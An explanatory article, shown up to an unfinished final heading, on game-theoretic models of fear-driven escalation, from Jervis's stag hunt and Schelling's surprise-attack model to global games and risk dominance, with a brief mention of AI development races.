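# Global games, noisy signals and fear-driven escalation in technology races

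## Restraint or racing: the game and its terms

Fear-driven escalation is a race or a war between states that would both have preferred to hold back. Each enters because it suspects the other is about to, and because coming second would be worse than a contest on even terms. The economist Thomas Schelling described the pattern in 1960 with a householder and a burglar, both armed and both willing to part peacefully. Economists and political scientists have since studied it with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One branch, the theory of global games, dates from the 1990s and studies players who each see their shared situation slightly differently. Researchers have applied such models to surprise attacks, arms races and runs on currencies. The same questions now arise over advanced artificial intelligence, though whether the models fit there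 depends on what each state could gain or lose.

### Four payoffs

Two states each choose once between restraint and racing in developing a technology, without seeing the other's choice. Restraint might mean keeping to an agreed limit or testing a system thoroughly before using it, while racing means developing the technology at full speed regardless. In older work on conflict, the two choices are peace and attack, and the analysis is the same.

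Each state assigns a payoff to each of four outcomes. V is its payoff from lasting mutual restraint, F from moving first against a restrained rival, M from both moving at once, and S from staying restrained while the rival moves.

| | Rival restrained | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrained | V | S |
| State races | F | M |

The entries belong to the state that chooses the row. The rival faces the same table with the roles reversed.

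V is the value of continued restraint over all future periods. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, give one way to calculate it in a model of war between two armed groups. Each period of peace brings a benefit π, and the game then continues to the next period. A player values a benefit one period away at a fraction δ of its present worth, so V = π/(1 − δ). With π = 1 and δ = 0.9, V is 10. A single attack ends the game and leaves each side with F if it moved first, M if both moved together, or S if it moved too late. They assume that F > M > S, but this doesn't determine where V ranks among the three, and much depends on that ranking.

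A state's *best reply* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the rival does. A pair of choices is a *Nash equilibrium* if each is a best reply to the other. Neither state would then gain by changing only its own choice, but the equilibrium may not be good for anyone.

### Three games

The **prisoner's dilemma** has the order F > V > M > S.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrained | Rival races |
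|---|---|---|
| State restrained | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 12 | 4 |

If its rival shows restraint, a state gets 12 from racing and 10 from restraint. If its rival races, it gets 4 from racing and 0 from restraint. Racing is therefore the best reply to either choice, so in the only equilibrium both states race and get 4 each, although they would get 10 each if both showed restraint. This result does not depend on fear, because a state that felt certain of its rival's goodwill would still race.

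If F falls from 12 to 8 and nothing else changes, the game becomes a **trust dilemma**, better known as the stag hunt, with the payoffs ordered V > F > M > S.

| Trust dilemma | Rival restrained | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrained | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 8 | 4 |

A state that expects restraint now does best to hold back as well, and a state that expects a race does best to race. There are two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both states prefer the former. What a state should do depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to race. Call that probability p. Restraint is worth 10(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 8(1 − p) + 4p, and the two are equal when p is one third. A state that puts the chance of a race at 40 percent should therefore race, although it thinks restraint the likelier choice and would much prefer it. For any payoffs in this order the tipping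 point is

p = (V − F) / [(V − F) + (M − S)].

The rival is doing the same sum about the state, so each has reason to worry about the other's worries.

In **chicken**, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other, a collision is the worst outcome, and the order is F > V > S > M.

| Chicken | Rival restrained | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrained | 10 | 4 |
| State races | 12 | 0 |

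In chicken, the best reply to racing is restraint. The game also has two equilibria in which the states make definite choices, but in each of them one state races and the other gives way. With these payoffs, a state that puts the chance of its rival racing above one third should back down, whereas in the trust dilemma the same suspicion would make it race. Baliga and Sjöström (2019) write in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* that fear of the opponent triggers aggression in games like the stag hunt, while in games like chicken aggression comes from a lack of fear. Of the three games, only the trust dilemma allows fear alone to make a state race when it would otherwise be content with restraint.

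Choices are *strategic complements* if a state's incentive to race grows as the rival becomes more likely to race, and *strategic substitutes* if it shrinks. They are complements when M − S is larger than F − V. This is true of the trust dilemma (4 against −2) but not of chicken (−4 against 2). It is also true of the prisoner's dilemma above (4 against 2), but does not change the state's choice there, because the state races either way.

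The technology of conflict partly determines which kind of game two states are in. Baliga and Sjöström study two players who can each claim disputed territory. They find that the players' actions are strategic complements when conflict does little damage and the first mover has a large advantage, and substitutes otherwise. In their model, a player who has made no claim can concede to avoid a fight. They note that where a surprise attack leads straight to war, actions could be complements even if conflict is very damaging, as long as the first mover's advantage is large.

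### Predatory, preemptive and preventive motives

Chassang and Padro i Miquel name the two differences in that test. The *predatory incentive*, F − V, is what a state gains by moving against a rival who stays restrained. The *preemptive incentive*, M − S, is what it gains by moving when the rival is moving too. In the prisoner's dilemma both are positive. In the trust dilemma the predatory incentive is negative and the preemptive incentive is positive, so each state prefers restraint if the other is restrained but wants to move if the other moves.

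RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, keeps the older distinction between "preemptive" and "preventive" attacks. Everyday speech often treats the two words as synonyms, as did American policy after 2001. An attack is preemptive when the attacker expects an imminent strike and wants to strike first rather than second. It is preventive when the attacker faces a more distant threat, usually a balance of power shifting in the enemy's favour, and wants to fight sooner rather than later. RAND's model case of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which opened the Six-Day War. Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq was preventive. International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence but usually rejects preventive ones.

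The table of four payoffs describes a single moment, so it can't represent the preventive motive. Representing that motive takes a second table for a later date, when the state's prospects are worse. A government that speeds up its programme because it believes the rival has secretly begun one is acting preemptively. If it speeds up because the rival's industry is growing faster than its own, its motive is preventive, and proof that the rival is holding back today would do little to reassure it.

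### Jervis and the stag hunt

In Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, hunters who all stay at their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) uses the story to model relations between states. He ranks the outcomes as in the trust dilemma, with mutual disarmament first, then being armed while others are not, then an arms competition, and last being disarmed while others are armed. Jervis suggests that a hunter might still expect another to give up his own first choice, because the other man may not understand the situation, may lack self-control when a rabbit appears, or may distrust a third member of the party. Once someone voices such a suspicion, the others become more willing to leave, which makes the suspicion more reasonable.

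People often use "security dilemma" as another name for this game, but Jervis uses it more narrowly, for one of three difficulties of international politics that the stag hunt lacks. The dilemma is that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make others less safe. A householder can bar his windows without threatening his neighbours, but the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. In the terms used here, one state's defensive step can lower the other's S and bring the other closer to the point at which it races. Jervis thinks the effect is strongest where leaders do not see it. In 1949 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told senators that only a guilty nation could think the NATO treaty was directed against it. A government that reasons this way will take a rival's alarm as proof of bad intentions.

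Jervis argues that mutual restraint becomes more likely if V or S rises, if F or M falls, or if each side more strongly expects the other to cooperate. These answers match the formula for the tipping point. Lowering M helps only up to a point, because once a breakdown is worse than being exploited, the game turns into chicken and each side can try to bully the other. He gives most weight to S. A hunter who will starve if he eats nothing today is likely to chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. In the numerical example, lowering S from 0 to −6 moves the tipping point from one third to one sixth.

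In these terms, the American debate over the hydrogen bomb was also a disagreement about S. Jervis recounts that opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

A 1903 British army memorandum, cited in Jervis's footnotes, gives nearly the whole table. It weighed building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel and Britain would only have spent the money. The memorandum concluded in favour of building. Jervis points out that it never considered the case in which neither side built, which biased the analysis. It therefore gives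 F, S and M but not V. Without V, we can't tell whether the two empires were in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, and therefore whether an understanding with Russia could have held without enforcement.

According to *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the stag hunt is generally an adequate model of how conflict arises among states with no authority above them. The Seistan case somewhat supports this view, since even the decision-makers had not worked out the payoffs.

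### What two equilibria leave open

When two states are in a trust dilemma and both know it, racing and mutual restraint are both possible under the theory, which gives no way to predict which will occur. Chassang and Padro i Miquel show that when the payoffs are common knowledge, mutual restraint can be an equilibrium whenever F is no greater than V, whatever the sizes of M and S. Restraint and racing both remain equilibria even if S falls from 0 to −600, which is awkward for a theory of fear because S is the payoff the states are afraid of.

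Expectations alone don't settle whether the two states hold back or race, because each state's expectations depend on the other's. A state should hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will, but the rival will be confident only if it expects the state to be confident, and so on without end.

Economists met the same difficulty in currency crises. A government that pegs its exchange rate may be able to withstand a few speculators selling its currency but not all of them at once, so each speculator wants to sell if the others will. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, observe that Europe's system of linked exchange rates was vulnerable to such an attack for at least two years before the crisis of the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year. Concerted selling at any point in those periods would have broken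 the peg, so self-fulfilling beliefs explain how an attack could succeed but not why it came when it did. A theory that takes beliefs as given also cannot predict whether a policy, for example a tax on speculation, would make an attack less likely. The same problem arises for rival states, because years of restraint, a sudden race with no change in anyone's payoffs, and a race that never comes are all consistent with the same payoff table.

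Morris and Shin trace the trouble to the assumption of common knowledge, which is much stronger than it sounds. A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who have each learned privately that their teacher will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. Once a student says it aloud to the class, each knows that the others know it too.

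Saying aloud what everybody already knows can change what people do. Two diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not his own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, which both already know, and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy have wiped their faces. Neither moves at the first ring, so each infers that the other also sees a messy face. Each now knows that his own face is messy, and both reach for a napkin at the second ring.

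Rival governments rarely have anything like common knowledge of each other's payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström doubt that Mao and Nehru could fully understand each other's domestic troubles before the 1962 war between China and India. Morris and Shin argue that speculators may all know a currency is sound and still attack it, because none of them can be sure what the others know.

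## Schelling's model of the reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Governments that are unsure what their rivals know have to guess, and also have to guess what their rivals are guessing. Schelling's RAND paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) asked whether such guessing could by itself turn a small danger into a war. The paper became chapter 9 of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

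Schelling begins with an armed householder and an armed burglar who would both rather part peacefully. But the burglar may think the householder wants to shoot, and the householder may think the burglar thinks so. Either belief is a reason to shoot first. Business partners who could each run off with the firm's money face the same problem, as do gang members who could each go to the police. Schelling suspected that a temptation too small to cause an attack by itself might grow as each side took account of the other's fear. He called this a "multiplier" effect and asked whether two rational players who understood their predicament could still be caught in it.

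One way to model the problem uses a series of probabilities. P₁ is the chance that the burglar would shoot even with nothing to fear. P₂ is the chance that he thinks the householder would, P₃ the chance that he thinks the householder thinks he would, and so on. The overall chance that he shoots is then 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…, which grows quickly as terms are added. Ten probabilities of 5 percent each give an overall chance of about 40 percent.

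Schelling rejected this approach because no rule generates the series. Each probability is a separate guess, the first few don't help predict the next, and the list stops wherever the player runs out of time or stamina. He saw that one could invent a game in which a roulette wheel determines who learns what about whom, and a formula would then give every term. But he thought such games were too special to explain much about the general problem.

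### A publicly known chance of irrational attack

Schelling started again with a payoff table and a single source of doubt about each side. If neither side attacks, each gets 1. A successful surprise attack gives the attacker h, which he set at 0.5, and the victim −0.5. If both attack at once, each gets 0. In the earlier notation, V = 1, F = 0.5, M = 0 and S = −0.5, so this is a trust dilemma.

Call the two sides East and West. Each may attack against its own better judgement, with a probability P that both sides know. Schelling left the cause open: a side might be irrational, might launch its forces by mistake, or might really prefer war. He also assumed that when both sides can see that mutual peace is the best outcome for both, they choose it. The chance of irrational attack changes what each choice is worth:

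| Chance of irrational attack, each side | Both choose peace | Attack a side that chose peace | Both attack | Choose peace, rival attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

In the middle row, if both sides choose peace, they both keep it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and this outcome is worth 1 to each side. East and West each have a 0.16 probability of attacking alone, so the possible gain of 0.5 cancels the possible loss. Peace is therefore worth 0.64, while a deliberate attack on a side that has chosen peace is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so neither side has a reason to attack. When each side has a 0.8 chance of attacking despite choosing peace, peace is worth only 0.04 and a deliberate attack is worth 0.1. This turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, and both sides attack.

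The dividing line is easy to find. If West has chosen peace but attacks anyway with probability P, East gets (1 − P) − Ph on average by holding back and (1 − P)h by attacking. Holding back is better when

(1 − P) − Ph > (1 − P)h,

which simplifies to **P < 1 − h**. With h at 0.5, East can tolerate any chance of irrational attack below one half. East's own P does not enter the comparison, because it affects only whether East carries out its choice, not which choice is better.

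For other payoffs the condition is P/(1 − P) < (V − F)/(M − S), which gives the same tipping point as the trust dilemma in the previous section. The probability there could be any belief about the rival, but here it is a minimum level of danger that reassurance cannot remove, so S now matters. Lowering S from 0 to −600 left both equilibria in place in the earlier trust dilemma, but here it cuts the tolerable P from one third to about one in 300.

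### Why the fears do not compound

Schelling found no multiplier in this game, meaning that the two sides' fears did not compound each other, even though the game seems to have everything needed for a spiral of suspicion. East must consider that West might attack irrationally, and also that West might strike first because it fears an irrational attack by East.

Suppose P is 0.4 for West and 0.3 for East. Neither figure reaches 0.5, so neither side would attack merely to forestall an irrational attack. Both sides know this, so East has no reason to fear a preemptive attack by West, and West has no reason to fear that East fears one. If West's figure is instead 0.51, East attacks for certain, and West, knowing this, attacks too. In both cases, further layers of suspicion add nothing because the first is enough to settle what each side does. Schelling calls the result "a pair of decisions, not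 a pair of probabilities about behavior."

The switch is abrupt. With East's P fixed at 0.2, peace is worth 0.25 to East and 0.55 to West when West's P is just below one half, but both get 0 when it is just above. The smaller of the two probabilities has no influence on what the sides choose. If both are under the limit, their exact values don't affect the choices, and if one is over it, the other can be anything from 0 to 1.

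Schelling also let the two sides move in turn, with each turn standing for one cycle of "he thinks I think". If each turn carries a new 10 percent chance of irrational attack by West, seven turns bring the total chance to 52 percent, and East does best to attack at once. This result depends on the total chance rising with each added turn. When Schelling instead spread a fixed total chance over the turns, the number of turns made no difference.

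This result depends partly on the assumption that the sides will choose peace whenever it is best for both. When P is 0.2 for each side, mutual attack is still an equilibrium, since a side that expects an attack gets 0 by attacking and −0.4 by holding back. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), written for their economics prize, notes that not all game theorists share Schelling's view that peace is the more plausible outcome. Schelling conceded that the assumption was questionable when peace is only slightly better than a surprise attack and, to be on the safe side, let P include the chance that somebody breaks discipline.

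### Nerves, votes and warning systems

The two sides' fears compound again once fear changes the likelihood of an attack by degrees. If the householder's hand shakes more the more he fears the burglar, and the burglar sees it and grows more nervous himself, each man's chance of firing raises the other's. Schelling thought this a theory of physiology rather than decision, because a rational player picks the better option and does not become "somewhat more likely" to shoot.

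A government, though, might behave like the nervous householder even if each of its members is perfectly decisive. If the members have different thresholds for going to war and decide by vote, a greater danger of being attacked brings more votes for striking first. If attendance is also partly random, the probability of a majority for war rises smoothly with the probability that the rival will attack.

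Schelling's main answer was the warning system. An operator who sees a blip on the radar can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for an attacking plane and set off a "retaliation" against a country that has not attacked. Better equipment reduces both errors, but with given equipment, requiring less evidence before reacting makes the first error less likely and the second more likely.

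Let R be the probability that a side's system detects a real attack, and B the probability that it triggers a war through a false alarm. B rises with R. A surprise attack succeeds only if the victim's system misses it, so F falls to h times the chance that the rival's system misses an attack, and S becomes −h times the chance that one's own system misses one. More sensitive systems on both sides therefore favour peace by lowering F and raising S, but they also work against it by raising each side's total chance of attacking by mistake.

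A rational government now chooses how readily it might attack in error, rather than simply whether to attack. If the rival becomes more likely to attack, missing a real attack becomes the more serious mistake, so the government accepts more false alarms. That makes it more dangerous to the rival, which reasons in the same way. However, a rival that improves its warning system also becomes harder to surprise, which makes attacking it by mistake less profitable. This can outweigh the increase in danger and lead the government to lower its own B.

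Where this process ends depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each raises its B by half a percentage point for every point the other adds, and something adds 3 points to East's. West adds 1.5, East adds another 0.75, and the increases shrink until East is 4 points higher than it began and West 2. In general the first shock grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − product of the two reaction rates).

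The multiplier here is 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33. With reaction rates of 0.9 it is about 5.3, and East's probability would end almost 16 points higher. If the product of the two reaction rates reaches 1, the series has no finite sum and both probabilities keep rising until something outside the formula stops them. Schelling called the system stable when the product is below 1 and explosive when it reaches 1.

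Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, points to a flaw in the adjustment process: each side acts as though the other's false-alarm rate were fixed, although it keeps changing in response. William Fellner, who taught Schelling economics, had criticised the same assumption in a standard model of two competing firms. The objection applies less to the end point. If neither side can see the other's settings and each must choose once, the same pair of false-alarm rates is an equilibrium between players who do anticipate each other. So rational players can end up more dangerous to each other than they would like, even without the step-by-step adjustment.

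### Why a state might blunt its own capacity for surprise

Both sides would gain from lower sensitivity. If their systems and their background chances of irrational attack are identical, the possible gains and losses from surprise cancel, leaving each with (1 − P)², where P now includes false alarms, and better detection does not raise this value. If the two sides could bind themselves to identical systems, they would do best with no warning system, provided that h is small enough for peace to hold without one. If h is above 1, they need some warning, because otherwise surprise attack would be more attractive than peace.

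Such an agreement is hard to enforce. Inspectors can count radars, but a system's sensitivity depends largely on how long a government would wait for confirmation in an emergency. A violation that mattered would lead to war, and it would then be too late for any legal remedy. Schelling therefore turned to measures a rival can see. A rich state might pay for improvements to its rival's warning system, or either state might give up some of its own ability to attack by surprise.

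A state can benefit from losing its ability to surprise its rival. Suppose the chance of irrational attack is 0.2 for East and 0.6 for West, in the original game with h at 0.5. Mutual peace is worth 0.12 to East and attack is worth 0.2, so East attacks. West would have preferred peace but expects this and attacks too, and both get 0. If East could not surprise West, attack would be worth 0 to East and peace would be worth 0.08, so East would hold back, and so would West. East would gain 0.08 and West would gain more than half a point.

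This works only for an intermediate level of danger. For h = 0.5, West's P has to lie between one half and two thirds. Above that range East would attack in self-defence, with no hope of surprise, and below it East already had no reason to attack. West must also be able to see the change. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because they can't do business until both have one.

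### From false alarms to "strategic stability"

According to Wilson, Schelling wrote the paper, including its warning-system model, in London between February and April 1958, while on leave from Yale. By then the US Air Force had begun to keep up to a third of its bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes, and planned to launch them on an early warning and recall them if the warning proved false. In April the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described how two bomber fleets, each launched in error, might meet over the Arctic and each take the other as proof of an attack.

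Wilson argues that the idea of stability came from economics rather than game theory. Schelling had trained in the 1940s on models derived from John Maynard Keynes, in which an increase in investment raises national income by some multiple of that increase, and the economy is stable if the multiple is finite. He had applied the same test, with the same crossing curves, to taxes and unemployment. The mathematical resemblance is close, but Schelling never acknowledged a connection, in print or to Wilson.

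The meaning of "stability" soon changed. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, had argued for years that the United States should protect its bombers so that enough would survive a first strike to retaliate. Wilson found that Wohlstetter began to mention stability in his notes only after Schelling's paper had circulated at RAND in spring 1958, and that he added "a stable equilibrium" by hand to a September draft of *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). This corrects the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which credits the 1959 published version of Wohlstetter's essay with inspiring Schelling. Wohlstetter did influence Schelling later, and by December 1958 Schelling had adopted his concern with protected forces.

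Chapter 10 of *The Strategy of Conflict* redefines a balance of terror as stable only when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back by striking first. Two gunfighters in a Western are evenly matched, but the balance between them is unstable because whoever shoots first lives. Under this definition, having more weapons can make the balance more stable. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. An attacker needs just over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. A rival who cheats on a limit by building a few hundred extra missiles therefore gains much less when the limit is high.

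This version became the standard by which American analysts judged weapons and treaties. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, says it arguably supplied the intellectual basis for the 1972 treaties limiting missile defences and long-range missiles, but finds that its advocates never agreed on a definition. The essay also stresses that the idea fit awkwardly with Schelling's other advice. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, he told President Kennedy that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to impress Soviet leaders with the risk of general war. Wilson thinks the two positions made sense to Schelling because he believed a stable system could withstand a shock, a belief that would have depended on reaction rates nobody had measured.

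### Different readings of the same situation

In both of Schelling's formal models, the two sides have the same information about their situation. In the first, both know the payoffs and both values of P. In the second, both know what the other's warning system can do, even if they can't see how it is set. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences judged that the modelling did "less than full justice to his intuition", because game theory did not yet have a proper way to treat players who are unsure of each other's payoffs.

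Uncertainty about the rival's motives is not enough to fill the gap if both sides know how uncertain they are. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) presents a modern version of Schelling's game in which each player may be a "bad type" who always attacks. The probability of this is common knowledge, and its accuracy makes no difference. As in the original game, both players attack if either side's mistrust is high enough. When the players meet repeatedly and sometimes misread each other's actions, they eventually cooperate if both sides can see the misreadings, but private misreadings can trap them in lasting conflict.

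Private estimates can also undo the argument that stopped Schelling's chain of suspicion. Let P be 0.4 on each side, so that attacking is worthwhile only if h is above 0.6, and suppose each government has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of h. East's estimate is 0.57, which gives it no reason to attack, but West's may be 0.62, which would give West one. Even if West's estimate is 0.58, West may worry that East's is 0.62. Each side then has grounds to fear the other's fear, though both are rational and h may be below 0.6. Working out how far such doubts spread requires a rule for what each side sees and how wrong it might be, from which each side's beliefs about the other's beliefs can be derived. Schelling's roulette-wheel games would have had such a rule, and the theory of global games later supplied one.

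## How small private doubts select one equilibrium

Carlsson and van Damme (1993) supplied such a rule in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. In what they called a *global game*, the payoffs are drawn at random from a wide range of possible games, and each player observes them only through a private signal with a small random error. Because the players know how large these errors tend to be, each can use its own signal to work out what the other has probably seen, what the other probably believes the first has seen, and so on. Carlsson and van Damme proved that in games with two players who each have two choices, this reasoning leaves only one outcome as the errors shrink towards zero, even where the same game without errors has two equilibria.

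Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain the result with an example by Carlsson and van Damme about whether to invest. It works equally well with restraint and racing:

| | Rival restrained | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrained | θ | θ − 1 |
| State races | 0 | 0 |

The number θ measures how much restraint is worth compared with racing. It might be high if the technology is dangerous to develop in a hurry. In the usual notation, V = θ, S = θ − 1, and F and M are both 0. The tipping-point formula then gives p = θ, so a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is below θ.

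Suppose first that θ is common knowledge. If it is above 1, restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does, and if it is below 0, racing is. These two ranges are the *dominance regions*. Between 0 and 1, the game is a trust dilemma (with F equal to M), and mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria throughout this range, even though restraint looks far more attractive at 0.95 than at 0.05.

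### Elimination from both ends

Each state now receives a signal equal to θ plus its own error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and every value of θ is equally likely before the signals arrive. A state with signal x therefore expects θ to be x on average. It also expects its rival's signal to be x on average, with a standard deviation of √2 σ because both signals contain errors.

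In an example with σ = 0.1, a state whose signal is below 0 expects racing to be better than restraint even if the rival holds back, so it races whatever it believes about the rival.

A state with a signal of 0.1 would prefer to hold back if the rival does, but there is a 24 percent chance that the rival's signal is below 0, in which case the rival will certainly race. Even if the rival holds back at every other signal, restraint is worth 0.1 − 0.24 = −0.14 on average, so the state races too. The same is true of any signal below 0.148, the point where the chance that the rival's signal is below 0 is also 14.8 percent.

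Both states can work this out, so both now know that a signal anywhere below 0.148 leads to racing. That changes the position of a state with a signal of 0.2. The chance that its rival's signal is below 0 is only 8 percent, which it could tolerate, but the chance that it is below 0.148 is 36 percent, which it can't. In general, if the rival is sure to race at signals below k, the state must race at every signal below the x that solves

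x = Φ((k − x) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The right-hand side is the chance that the rival's signal is below k. Each solution serves as k in the next round.

The same argument works downwards from the top. A state with a signal above 1 holds back whatever it thinks of its rival, which makes restraint safe for a state with a signal slightly below 1, and so on. Game theorists call this procedure *iterated elimination of dominated strategies*: in each round, they strike out the choices that cannot be best given what the earlier rounds have left. Solving the equation repeatedly gives these boundaries:

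| Round | Races below (σ = 0.1) | Holds back above (σ = 0.1) | Races below (σ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two boundaries meet at 0.5, so that is the *cutoff*. A state races if its signal is below the cutoff and holds back if it is above.

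Mutual restraint is better for both states whenever θ is above 0, but they achieve it only when θ is above about 0.5. Between those values, both states race even though neither would gain by racing against a restrained rival.

Signal errors can also lead a state to race when θ is above the cutoff. If θ is 0.6 and σ is 0.1, each state has an 84 percent chance of receiving a signal above 0.5 and holding back. Both hold back 71 percent of the time, but 27 percent of the time one holds back while the other races. If σ is 0.01 instead, both almost always hold back.

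### Why the result survives as the errors vanish

The two equilibria do not return as σ approaches 0, even though both states then know θ almost exactly. This is because, when a state's signal falls exactly on the cutoff, its rival's signal is as likely to be above the cutoff as below it, whether σ is 0.1 or a millionth. More accurate signals are closer together but don't reveal which is higher. The state therefore assigns a probability of one half to its rival racing. Restraint is then worth θ − 1/2 to it, so it is indifferent only if θ is one half.

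Private signals also keep the states from having common knowledge about θ. Suppose σ is 0.01 and both states see a signal of 0.4. Each is at least 90 percent sure that θ is above 0.2, and at least 90 percent sure that the other is at least 90 percent sure of this. This pattern holds for 11 layers of belief but fails at the twelfth, because each added layer allows for one more error and uses up about 0.018 of the distance between 0.4 and 0.2. A smaller σ adds more layers, but the number is always finite. Morris and Shin use the values 0.4 and 0.2 to show how much the missing layers matter. If it were common knowledge that θ was above 0.2, both states could reasonably hold back. With private signals of 0.4, they race, however many layers of near-certainty they share.

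At σ = 0.01, a state with a signal of 0.4 is practically certain that θ is above 0, because otherwise the signal would have to be wrong by at least 40 standard deviations. It still races because of a chain of doubts that ends in the region below 0, even though neither state believes θ is there.

### Risk dominance and even odds

For other payoffs, the selected outcome is the one that passes a test called *risk dominance*, which the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had proposed in 1988. It compares what each state would lose by departing alone from each equilibrium. Departing from mutual restraint costs a state V − F, and departing from mutual racing costs it M − S. Mutual restraint is risk dominant if the product of the two states' losses from leaving it is larger than the product of their losses from leaving mutual racing:

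(V₁ − F₁)(V₂ − F₂) > (M₁ − S₁)(M₂ − S₂).

If the states are identical, this reduces to V − F > M − S. This is equivalent to the tipping point being above one half, and to restraint being the best reply to even odds.

In the trust dilemma from the first section, V was 10, F was 8, M was 4 and S was 0. A state loses 2 by abandoning mutual restraint and 4 by abandoning mutual racing, so racing is risk dominant, even though it gives each state 4 instead of 10. S now matters as well, because with the other payoffs unchanged, the states hold back only if S is above 2.

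When the states differ, restraint prevails if their tipping points add up to more than 1. *Global Games* (Oyama 2024) gives a short proof based on a symmetry between the two cutoffs. If a state at its own cutoff thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its rival's signal is below the rival's cutoff, then the rival, at its own cutoff, must think there is a 40 percent chance that the first state's signal is below the first state's cutoff. The two probabilities always add up to 1. A state at its cutoff is indifferent, so the probability it assigns must equal its tipping point. The boundary between the two outcomes is therefore where the tipping points add up to 1.

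A calm state can make up for a nervous one, up to a point. If the calm state holds back when the chance of a race is below 80 percent, and the nervous state only when it is below 30 percent, their tipping points sum to 1.1 and both hold back. If the nervous state's tipping point falls to 15 percent, the sum is 0.95 and both race, even though the calm state's payoffs have not changed.

Morris and Shin extend the even-odds rule to games with many identical players. Each player should act as if the share of others making a given choice were equally likely to be anything from none to all. They call this belief "Laplacian", after Pierre-Simon Laplace's advice to treat unknown possibilities as equally probable. The belief is accurate only for a player whose signal is at the cutoff. In the two-state example with σ = 0.1, a state with a signal of 0.9 should be almost certain that its rival will hold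 back. But the rule still gives the right action, because a state that would hold back at even odds will also hold back when its rival is more likely to do so.

The number of states matters a great deal if one racer is enough to spoil restraint for everyone, but not if each additional racer does the same harm. In a three-player example from Morris and Shin, the cutoff rises from one half towards two thirds as the harm done by one defector approaches the harm done by two. With ten states, the same rule would put the cutoff at 0.9, because a state with no idea how many of the other nine will hold back sees only a one in ten chance that all nine will.

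A single prediction also lets analysts study the effect of a policy such as a tax on currency speculation. In the MIT lecture *Global Games*, Yildiz shows that in the global-game version a higher transaction cost shrinks the range of economic conditions in which speculators attack. Central banks still use the method. *Multiple equilibria?*, a Bundesbank survey by Anand and König (2026), recommends it for judging when liquidity support or disclosure rules would make a financial system more stable.

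### Schelling's matrix again

Schelling wrote thirty years before Harsanyi and Selten published their test, but it is easy to apply to his payoffs. His condition for peace is P < 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack. With even odds, P = 0.5, the condition becomes h < 0.5. Schelling set h at exactly 0.5, so his matrix is on the boundary between the two outcomes.

He had found that peace was secure at that value when P was 0. If each side is privately unsure of h and thinks it just possible that h is above 1, both attack whenever h is clearly above 0.5, even though both are always rational.

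When irrational attack is also possible, a side at its cutoff sees a (1 + P)/2 chance of being attacked. It gives even odds to a deliberate attack, and if the rival decides against one, there is still a chance P that it attacks anyway. For small errors, peace then requires h < (1 − P)/2, half the limit Schelling found. At P = 0.4, the limit falls from 0.6 to 0.3. East and West estimate h at 0.57 and 0.58, so both would attack, although each believes h is too low to justify attacking a rival who wants peace.

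Private doubts can make two players' fears compound even when both are rational, as Schelling first suspected. Morris and Shin write that a "grain of doubt" about the opponent has large consequences in these games, and they credit van Damme with connecting this in 1997 to Schelling's analysis.

### What the argument needs

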